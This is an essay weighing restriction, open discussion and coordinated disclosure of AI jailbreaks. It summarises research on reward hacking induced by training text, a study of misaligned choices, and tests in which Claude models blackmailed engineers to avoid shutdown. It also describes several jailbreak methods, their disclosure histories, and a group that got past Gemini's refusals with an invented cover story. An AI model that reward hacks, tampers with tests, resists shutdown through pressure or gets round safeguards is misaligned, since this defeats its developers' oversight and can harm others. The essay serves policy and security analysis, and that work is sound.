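The second argument is that online discussion may affect AI models that train on it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published in January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent, for example by tampering with the test that grades the model's code.

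The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of documents. One described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither collection contained demonstrations. The first had 149.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second had 92.3 million. They trained several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

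In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said it doesn't. A separate Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, showed a similar pattern. But the second-largest model did not cheat more after training on the first set, and the researchers could not explain why. After they added realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the worst effects, such as tampering with tests, mostly disappeared, though some milder ones remained. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

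*Consider keeping your threat models private*, an EA Forum post from early February 2025, recommended private discussion of dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially horrific, but accepted that most discussion could stay public. The following month, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the broader worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

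Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea at an earlier stage of training. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

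The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For instance, a model might have to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

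| Training text | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results support part of the worry. Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned choices in both sets of questions. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from removing text about misbehavior. Adding billions of tokens about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. After further training as an assistant, the model given that added text made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did find lasting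 increases when they added the bad examples late in training. They ran each version only once, and they tested models far smaller than leading ones, using multiple-choice questions instead of tasks to carry out.

Tests of Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models also provide some evidence. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Anthropic's safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so they fell back on patterns from their original training text, probably including science fiction. Leistner (2026) reported the finding for Euronews under a blunter headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Kutasov and colleagues tested their explanation by adding documents about the principles Anthropic wants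 Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI, to the training text. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but they did not train a model without the old stories.

That result suggests that developers could address the problem without restricting forums, by filtering their training data or adding better examples. AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, makes this case in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that developers should clean their data if the effect proves serious. The quantities in the experiments support the first point. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect within about 59 million tokens (some 44 million words), all on one subject. A single Reddit thread is tiny by comparison, and a developer would mix it with trillions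 of words about other things.

Silencing forums might even remove useful training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. A model trained without any discussion of the subject may have less to draw on when it faces such a choice. Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

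These experiments concern descriptions of AI misbehavior, and none tested the effect of public jailbreak prompts. A narrow rule against working prompts would leave such descriptions up. Moderators who applied the training-data argument to forums would therefore restrict warnings and analysis that are fairly safe according to the first argument.

The case for restriction is stronger for a few specialized posts. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may still need to filter detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's reasoning, since a model trained on them could learn to tell when it is being monitored. Forums could help with little inconvenience to readers. In response to the EA Forum post, one commenter offered to look into showing some posts only to logged-in users. This would hide those posts from many of the programs that collect training data, while members could still read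 and debate them.

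## The case for open discussion

Deleting a post about a jailbreak leaves the flaw in the model. It may hide the method from some attackers, but it also leaves users unaware of the danger and takes some pressure off the company that could fix the flaw. Security researchers made this argument about software in the 1990s, and it has roots in 19th-century cryptography.

### Designing for an enemy who knows the system

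In an 1883 paper on military codes, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a code should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, which Claude Shannon shortened to "the enemy knows the system". After a leak, an army can change its key more quickly and easily than its whole method of encryption. Engineers call relying on a secret method "security through obscurity", and most accept it only as an addition to stronger protection.

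By this standard, a safeguard that fails as soon as someone posts one prompt on Reddit was already inadequate. Developers should assume that attackers have read every jailbreak anyone has posted.

That is good advice for developers, but it doesn't determine what a forum should allow. An army that assumes the enemy knows its code still has no reason to give the enemy a copy. A chatbot also has nothing quite like a key, a small secret that its owner can change to restore security.

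### The full-disclosure movement

Early discussion of software flaws was partly private. From 1989 to 1991, Neil Gorsuch ran a mailing list called Zardoz and approved subscribers one at a time, most of them system administrators. Hackers hunted for its archives, and many knew that its postings were circulating among hackers. In November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open list that published flaws whether or not the software's maker had responded. He was reacting to what he saw as the failings of existing institutions, particularly CERT, which coordinated responses to security problems. Bugtraq became the main home of full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix.

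Bruce Schneier, a security expert and writer, defended public disclosure of security flaws in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued that a company treats flaws as a public relations problem because they hurt its customers much more than the company itself, so people who want a flaw fixed have to make that problem worse.

According to Schneier, researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed them as "theoretical". Companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. A 2001 article on the Information Security News mailing list gave a similar history but added that hackers also used the public lists to learn about flaws and write exploits.

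Schneier approved of giving companies a head start before publication, which people then called responsible disclosure, but thought it worked only because researchers could still publish if a company did nothing. He had also claimed that only full disclosure forces companies to act, and in 2006 a writer on the security blog Shostack + Friends replied that the threat of disclosure is what moves them. If so, a forum can help by keeping publication available as a last resort, even if most people never use it.

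### Why people jailbreak chatbots in public

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and discussed it openly. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Participants included senior scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most did it for fun, and curiosity was another common motive. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted people to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had the technology under control, because "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Others hoped to get a job or attention online. Only one recalled a complaint, from somebody who thought publicizing jailbreaks was making them more popular.

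The researchers recruited people who already posted in public, and they acknowledged that participants were unlikely to admit to crimes. The interviews are therefore a good guide to hobbyists and professionals of that period, but not to criminals.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024. Among 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly, about a quarter had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. They were about equally likely to cite fun, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting the information. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with researchers who study attacks on models. At least one team had collected forum discussions to see what people try outside the laboratory, which would be harder to study if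 forums were closed.

Pliny the Liberator advocates publishing jailbreaks and has a collection of them on GitHub. In December 2025, Pliny and fellow jailbreaker John V gave an interview for Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*. The show's notes describe their group, BT6, as 28 hackers devoted to "radical transparency" who turn down work if they can't release the data. Pliny had not taken part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty because of a dispute that included a demand for open data. The notes also summarize the pair's view that safeguards are "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer, since open models are close behind closed ones. According to a summary of another interview, TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, Pliny also believes that publishing jailbreaks and companies' hidden instructions to their models helps users understand the systems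 they rely on.

These aims differ from those of the full-disclosure movement. Schneier wanted companies to fix security flaws, while Pliny talks about liberating the models and objects to many of the restrictions themselves. Global Village Space, summarizing a 2024 interview, listed a dislike of being told what not to do among Pliny's motives. If a company fixed every jailbreak Pliny published, it would be doing what Schneier asked for, but Pliny might consider that a step backward.

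Some advocates of open models are more worried about who controls AI. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, complained that companies ask the public to trust them while keeping secret the tradeoffs they make between capability and safety. He called for funding open-source models whose origins and biases people can examine. The newsletter mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* (2026), warned that keeping flaws private concentrates risk in a few leading AI companies, as it once did in large software companies.

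### Attackers already share their methods

If attackers already have a jailbreak, deleting it from a public forum mostly keeps it from people who would use it for defense. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a paper comparing jailbreaks with coercive control, justified its own publication this way. Its authors expected publication to help security researchers more than attackers, because jailbreaks spread freely within jailbreaking communities but few outsiders study them. The leaks from Zardoz also suggest that a restricted list may not keep information from determined hackers for long.

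This argument holds only if the people likely to do harm already know the method and defenders can use what they learn from open discussion. It is easy to overestimate how many of those people know the method, since a prompt that is well known on one Discord server may be unknown to an angry teenager or a small-time fraudster.

The second condition is more plausible, because defenders include many people outside the AI companies. One of Inie and colleagues' participants described a website that generated illustrated stories for children. The participant explained an attack to someone else, who then got the site to show people being beheaded. The participant thought developers had to know about such attacks because they shouldn't build some products without a fix. But a developer deciding whether to build a children's website needs to know only that the attack exists and roughly what it can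 do. A working prompt becomes useful when the developer tests the finished site.

AI may also be making secrecy less useful for ordinary software. Schneier wrote in September 2026 that the time available to install a patch had shrunk to "immediately", partly because AI can work out from a patch how to attack computers that don't yet have it. But developers change hosted chatbots on their own servers, so they don't have to send out a patch that attackers could study.

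### Publicity forces repair

Schneier's argument works for AI only if bad publicity harms the developer and the developer can fix the problem. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI pointed out in its *Security Stress Test* that a shared jailbreak can then enable misuse indefinitely.

The first condition may also be weaker than it was for software. A flaw in an email program exposes the customer's own messages, which gives the customer a reason to complain or switch. A jailbreak often gives the customer what they asked for, and the victim is somebody else. Businesses that use a model in their products still have reason to care, as do governments.

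Public knowledge of a jailbreak hasn't always produced a lasting repair. In 2025, Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University had jailbroken many leading chatbots with a method discovered more than seven months earlier. That April, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had publicly warned of a jailbreak called Inception. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who had worked with CERT staff reported a jailbreak of that name to Anthropic, which marked it as resolved. Shortly before the company went public in 2026, the researcher found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher said that Anthropic had not answered further reports. A supporter of full disclosure could reply that few customers read CERT notices, so the pressure to fix the problem was never very strong. Pliny's experience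 is also mixed, since many of the published methods kept working for months, according to TWiT's summary.

Governments can apply much more pressure. After the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. The officials acted on reports, and nobody had to post a working prompt on a forum. Publicity can also create pressure without revealing the prompt, because people other than the developer mainly need to know that the jailbreak hasn't been fixed.

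### People need to know how well safeguards work

Schneier argued in 2007 that secrecy prevents people from judging their own risk, whether they are choosing software or voting. Today a hospital might want to know how easily patients could jailbreak its chatbot, and a legislator might want to know whether a company's safety promises are true. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want people to report jailbreaks privately first, but they also think policymakers, users and the public should learn that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to tell them.

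This only helps if the information lets people compare systems. A screenshot of a chatbot swearing shows that something went wrong once, but it gives a buyer little idea of whether another product would be safer. One chatbot might appear in hundreds of such screenshots just because more people use it.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost to break each model, which lets a buyer compare models without seeing any jailbreaks. Gleave used the results to argue that voluntary commitments are inadequate and that AI needs outside standards. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that people should not read them as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. They could debate the results in public without anyone publishing the attacks.

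### Outsiders find flaws that staff miss

A company can hire only so many testers, and they may share the same blind spots. The public includes people with many kinds of knowledge and plenty of free time. In the interviews from 2022 and 2023, participants described borrowing and adapting each other's prompts, often in group chats, and one compared the process to improv. Members of professional testing teams also used Twitter to collect methods. Inie and colleagues describe the public collections as a resource for developers.

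The case for open discussion depends on outsiders finding flaws that staff would miss and on public sharing helping them do it. There is good evidence for the first part. FAR.AI, for example, found serious flaws in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). But it then worked with both companies to reduce the risks. Davies and his AISI team have also worked with most of the leading developers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack a new safeguard, and its application form had categories for hobbyists and beginners. A company can therefore get help from many outsiders without anyone posting their methods publicly.

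Even so, companies may depend on public discussion more than these programs suggest. Most of the people Anthropic invited already had experience with jailbreaking, and some may have learned from prompts that others posted. The strongest argument for sharing exact prompts is that people learn by trying and changing them. Someone who only wants to learn could start with old prompts that developers have already blocked, though these are less helpful for finding what the newest safeguards miss.

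### How much evidence a warning needs

People can usually warn others that a safeguard fails without publishing a prompt that breaks it. The usual reply is that companies can easily dismiss unsupported claims, as Schneier says software companies once did. In *Faux Disclosure* (2006), he shared an essay about two researchers who said they could take over an Apple laptop in less than a minute. They played a video of the attack at a security conference but withheld important details, so the audience couldn't test it. The Fable 5 dispute had a similar problem. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially "narrow" and "non-universal", and CNAS wrote in late June that the jailbreak's exact severity remained contested.

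This is a good reason to give the evidence to somebody independent of the company. A trusted tester can run the prompt, confirm what it does and publish the result, as CERT and FAR.AI have done in different ways. A forum poster can also show a redacted output, but readers then have to trust that it is genuine.

The reply is stronger when a person can't find an independent tester or the company threatens to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *Coders' Rights Project* that companies and government agencies have made legal threats to stop researchers from publishing flaws or code that demonstrates them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the model's developer. For someone in that position, a public post with convincing evidence may be the only way to get a response.

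Some research also needs the exact text of a jailbreak. *Blind Compliance* reproduced one because its argument about the jailbreak's language required quoting it. The paper used one whose creator already took public credit for it. That is a reasonable exception for a prompt already widely available, but it offers little support for posting a new one.

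## The case for reporting first and publishing later

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Its supporters want an embargo, or agreed period of secrecy, because they think, like supporters of restrictions, that a working prompt is dangerous while the flaw remains open. They want the embargo to have an end date because they also think, like supporters of open discussion, that companies tend to neglect flaws they expect to stay secret.

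### How it works for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws and arranged fixes with the companies affected since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. The process in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes down to five steps. (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.)

1. Find: Someone discovers a flaw.
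2. Report: The finder describes it to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. Confirm: The maker checks that the problem is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Repair: The maker develops and tests a fix, and the finder confirms that it works.
5. Publish: The finder, the maker or both announce the flaw and the remedy, and users install the fix.

Often the only parties to a disclosure are the person who found the flaw and the company that makes the product. If the company doesn't answer, the finder can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the company, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. They plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, so a company can't prevent publication by ignoring them.

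CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule on Bugtraq, the main mailing list of the full-disclosure movement. Under the rule, it publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains why it neither publishes at once nor waits indefinitely. Large organizations already find 45 days difficult, but if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, finders often feel they have to release the details themselves to force a repair. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC also said in 2000 that it would continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw.

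Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in software from many companies, became known for giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Its researchers had previously let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to an FAQ that Project Zero (2019) has since updated. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix available to users. One company responded 40% faster than before. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline, and Project Zero acknowledges that some companies gave its reports priority over reports without a deadline.

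Each party gives something up. The finder can't publish immediately, and may lose the credit if somebody else publishes first. The company can't keep the flaw secret forever. Users go without a warning for weeks while relying on a product that its maker knows is flawed. Project Zero tried to reduce this last problem in July 2025 by announcing a trial in which it would name the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but keep the details private (Willis, 2025). The equivalent on a forum would be a post saying that a model's safeguards can fail and that the developer has been told, without explaining how the safeguards fail.

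Research on ordinary software suggests that delaying publication protects people. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. The data came from 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary for LSE. Attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure. The researchers also warned that limited disclosure, without public pressure, may hide how urgent a repair is.

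### Why embargoes are getting shorter

An embargo works only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI has made it easier for them to find flaws in software. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Project Zero used to wait an extra 30 days before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users could install the fix. It ended that delay on November 13, 2026, because attackers can now learn the details from the patch. It will also shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. It is phasing in the shorter deadline because companies warned that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

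Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic said other people were independently finding the same flaws more often. Some open-source programmers have gone further. Willy Tarreau said he had predicted the end of embargoes, in a message quoted in Ruano Rincón's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). He now releases his fixes after removing unnecessary details from the notes on them.

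These changes concern software, and people may rediscover jailbreaks at a different rate. A missed deadline can also do more damage with a jailbreak. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one part of an attack and turning that into a working attack takes considerable skill, but a jailbreak prompt may need no further work. If a company ignores the report and the finder publishes the prompt as threatened, the public may suffer more than the company.

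### What AI researchers publish and what they withhold

AI researchers have often dealt with this problem by publishing their general findings but not their prompts. In February 2026, the UK's AISI published a new way to break the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI used against biological misuse. The researchers had told both companies at least six weeks earlier, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help and developed defenses against it.

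The researchers withheld the prompts, the code and important details of the method, and gave no date for releasing them. But they published their main recommendation, to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request separately. To check whether withholding the details made a difference, they watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper. They concluded that doing so would require substantial further research. A researcher at a leading company had taken several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help.

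The companies were still working on their defenses when AISI published. The researchers didn't expect a simple patch to solve the problem, so waiting for a complete fix could have delayed publication indefinitely. They also thought sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas, and that people protecting other AI systems needed a warning.

Private reports can also lead to repairs larger than a patch. In 2025, British and American government testers reported flaws in Anthropic's safeguards to the company, which described the work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. One jailbreak was so serious that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system, according to CyberScoop. But these testers already had agreements with the company and special access to its systems, which most people who find jailbreaks do not have.

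Researchers without those relationships have had less success. In a study published in November 2025, a team at DexAI tested 25 models with harmful requests written in verse. The team alerted all the companies before publishing, but only Anthropic responded, according to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. Kaspersky's *Jailbreaking in verse* reports that the team kept the harmful prompts private. Withholding them probably offered less protection than in AISI's case, because the public description revealed the basic idea and the technique required little skill.

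In another case, researchers reported a jailbreak to Anthropic in April 2026 and to OpenAI and Google on May 20. They published *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* in September, giving all three companies more than three months to act. OpenAI replied within days, and the researchers sent it a full transcript of a successful attack. They got no meaningful feedback from Anthropic and no reply from Google.

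Some researchers withhold prompts but don't report the flaw first. *ADVERSA* (2026) explains that its author told no company because the general type of jailbreak was already public. Other researchers can ask the author for the withheld material. Not reporting is reasonable if a report would tell the developer nothing new, but a developer may know about a type of jailbreak without knowing that a particular version still works on its latest model.

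Reporting first can also protect people from flaws unrelated to jailbreaks. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that AI agents could identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had released as a dataset. The author contacted Anthropic within a day of the release and published the following month. The paper omitted the participants' identities, as well as the prompts and instructions that would have made the method easy to copy.

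Researchers may also have reason to withhold exact prompts from the developer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends telling developers what kind of failure a test has found but keeping the test prompts secret. Otherwise, a developer could train its model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw. Authorized auditors could still examine the prompts and results, so the public wouldn't have to take either side's word for what happened. Keeping prompts secret makes sense for a test that researchers want to reuse, but a developer urgently trying to fix a newly reported jailbreak is more likely to need the prompt.

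When a jailbreak affects several companies' models, telling all of them is risky because, as CERT/CC warns, leaks become more likely as more parties join an embargo. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form that can send one report to several developers and coordinators, which would save the finder time but wouldn't prevent leaks. Finders may also have signed agreements that stop them from telling anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast traditional embargoes of a few months with the open-ended secrecy that some AI companies require in their bounty programs. A finder who needs the company's consent to publish loses the main source of pressure that makes coordinated disclosure work.

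### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Security experts have long had two conflicting slogans about secrecy: "no security through obscurity", which engineers use, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. Peter Swire, an American law professor, wrote about this conflict to the Full Disclosure mailing list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he explains when each slogan is right by comparing how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

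| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

In the public-domain case, disclosure does little to help attackers or defenders. In the open-source case, publishing a program's code lets many people find and fix its flaws while helping attackers little. In the military case, disclosure helps only attackers, as when announcing a ship's sailing time helps an enemy submarine. In the information-sharing case, disclosure could greatly help both sides, which is a reason to tell defenders without telling everyone. A new jailbreak of a hosted chatbot usually fits this last case best.

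Swire also distinguishes first attacks from repeated ones. Secrecy protects a military base better than a firewall, because an army attacking for the first time may not know about the base's hidden defenses, while someone attacking a firewall over the internet can keep trying and learn from each failure. A chatbot is more like the firewall, although a company can make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts that keep triggering its filters. A developer therefore shouldn't expect the first finder's silence to keep attackers from learning of a flaw for long.

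According to Swire, secrecy works better when defenders can recognize each other and someone has the authority to put a defense in place. Openness helps more when many outsiders need to act and nobody can reach them without also informing attackers. A hosted chatbot is closer to the first case, because its developer can receive a private report and fix the product for everyone. An open-weight model is closer to the second, because nobody has a list of everyone running a copy. A public warning may be the only way to tell those users to add a filter or stop using the model, though it may not need to include the jailbreak prompt.

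*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised Swire's paper but called its model "semi-mathematical" because he ranks each factor as high or low without giving numbers. Numbers make it easier to see how the choice depends on the circumstances.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw and misuse it 10 times a day. If the finder publishes a working prompt, misuse rises to 400 times a day, but bad publicity makes the company fix the flaw in 5 days. If the finder reports it privately, misuse stays at 10 a day and the company takes 30 days. If a platform removes the post and nobody tells the company, misuse stays at 10 a day for a year.

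The total harm is the number of misuses per day multiplied by the number of days the flaw stays open:

- Publish at once: 400 × 5 = 2,000
- Report privately: 10 × 30 = 300
- Suppress and never report: 10 × 365 = 3,650

Private reporting is by far the best option in this case. Suppression is the worst because it leaves the flaw unfixed for so long, even though it keeps daily misuse low. The finder can publish after the 30 days without further harm, provided the fix holds.

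The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the total number of misuses over a year.

| What changes | Publish at once | Report privately | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 300 | 3,650 |
| The company ignores the private report | 2,000 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Attackers find the flaw unaided and misuse it 100 times a day | 2,000 | 3,000 | 36,500 |
| Nobody can repair the flaw | 146,000 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
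| Publicity doesn't speed up the repair, which takes 30 days | 12,000 | 300 | 3,650 |
| The deleted prompt moves to another site, causing 50 misuses a day | 2,000 | 300 | 18,250 |

If the company ignores the report and the finder says nothing more, private reporting is no better than suppression. A deadline for publication limits the damage. If the finder publishes after 90 days and the company then fixes the flaw in 5, the total is 900 + 2,000 = 2,900. That is still worse than publishing at once, so a deadline is most useful when the prospect of publication gets the company to act before the 90 days are up.

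Rediscovery can also make publishing at once the better choice. If the repair takes 30 days, private reporting leads to fewer misuses than publishing at once only if attackers who find the flaw on their own misuse it fewer than about 67 times a day. At the original rate of 10 a day, the company could take up to 200 days to repair the flaw before private reporting became the worse option. How often attackers find flaws on their own therefore affects how long an embargo should last, which is why Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening theirs.

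The case against publishing a working prompt, even after a delay, is stronger when nobody can repair the flaw. If the finder reported the flaw privately and published the prompt 30 days later, the year's total would still be 134,300. The finder could avoid most of that harm by publishing the general finding without the prompt, as AISI did. The figure for publication is probably too high, since people may lose interest in a prompt within a year, but it would have to fall by more than 97% to match the figure for private reporting.

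The example leaves out the benefits of publication, such as warning users and helping researchers build better safeguards. It also counts every misuse equally, though one successful request for help with a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of rude jokes. In practice, fixes often block only some versions of a jailbreak.

These figures are invented, and much of the disagreement between the three positions is about the real ones. Supporters of restriction expect a published prompt to spread widely and a repair to take a long time. Supporters of open discussion expect attackers to find the flaw anyway, companies to ignore private reports, and banned discussion to continue on another site. Coordinated disclosure works best when attackers are slow to find the flaw themselves and the company has a reporting channel that leads to a quick repair.

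## Whether attackers gain from public discussion

The invented example assumed that publishing a working prompt would raise misuse from 10 to 400 times a day. Nobody seems to have measured the real increase for any jailbreak. Researchers have studied parts of the question, including how often public prompts work, whether offenders use them, and what those offenders could do without them.

### How often public prompts work

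For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 unique jailbreaks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, such as by paraphrasing or translating it, and tested the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content. The models refused 52.9% of the time and gave a partial or ambiguous answer 44.9% of the time.

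| Where the jailbreaks came from | Number | Success on all models | Success on Claude models | Success on OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Attack success rates ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models weren't always safer, since the rate for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

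The 2.0% figure probably understates what a determined reader could do with the collection. Some of the 71 alterations may have broken prompts that worked as posted. The figure also averages good prompts with bad ones, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, fifty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a bad prompt tends to fail every time. The company may also ban the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

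The paper's success rates are also inconsistent. A separate analysis of 22,152 tests gives rates of about 11% for low-risk jailbreaks and 17% for moderate-risk ones, and the paper doesn't explain why these are so much higher than 2.0%. None of the jailbreaks was rated high-risk. Gasmi and colleagues suspect that people keep the most dangerous ones private, but they couldn't check because they searched only public sources in English.

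Shen and colleagues found that five of the best public jailbreak prompts in 2023 succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days. But many of the test questions were fairly mild. Across the six models tested, jailbreaks worked best on questions about political lobbying, followed by legal opinions and pornography. One early open model, Dolly, answered about 86% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. The gap between the 95% and the 2.0% from 2025 doesn't show how much safeguards improved, because the 95% covers only the best prompts while the 2.0% is an average.

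By 2026, whether attackers gained from public discussion depended heavily on the product. FAR.AI's automated search broke Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58 but failed against Claude Fable 5, which suggests that someone reusing old prompts would have much more success with Grok.

Even when a jailbreak works, the answer may be poor. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, so they could jailbreak the models and mark the answers. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%. An attacker who can't recognize a wrong answer may therefore gain less than the success rates imply.

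### Whether serious attackers use them

The most direct evidence comes from Google, which can see what people type into its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes the jailbreak attempts it found as basic and based on public prompts. Computer Weekly reported only a "handful" of attempts. In one, a hacking group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini wrote a short program to convert data between formats, then refused to write the same program in another programming language.

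Some serious attackers do try public prompts, but in these cases they gained little from them. Later that year, attackers had more success with stories of their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that got past a refusal by inventing an innocent reason for its request, then reused the story for other work. Google says it has since strengthened Gemini against this.

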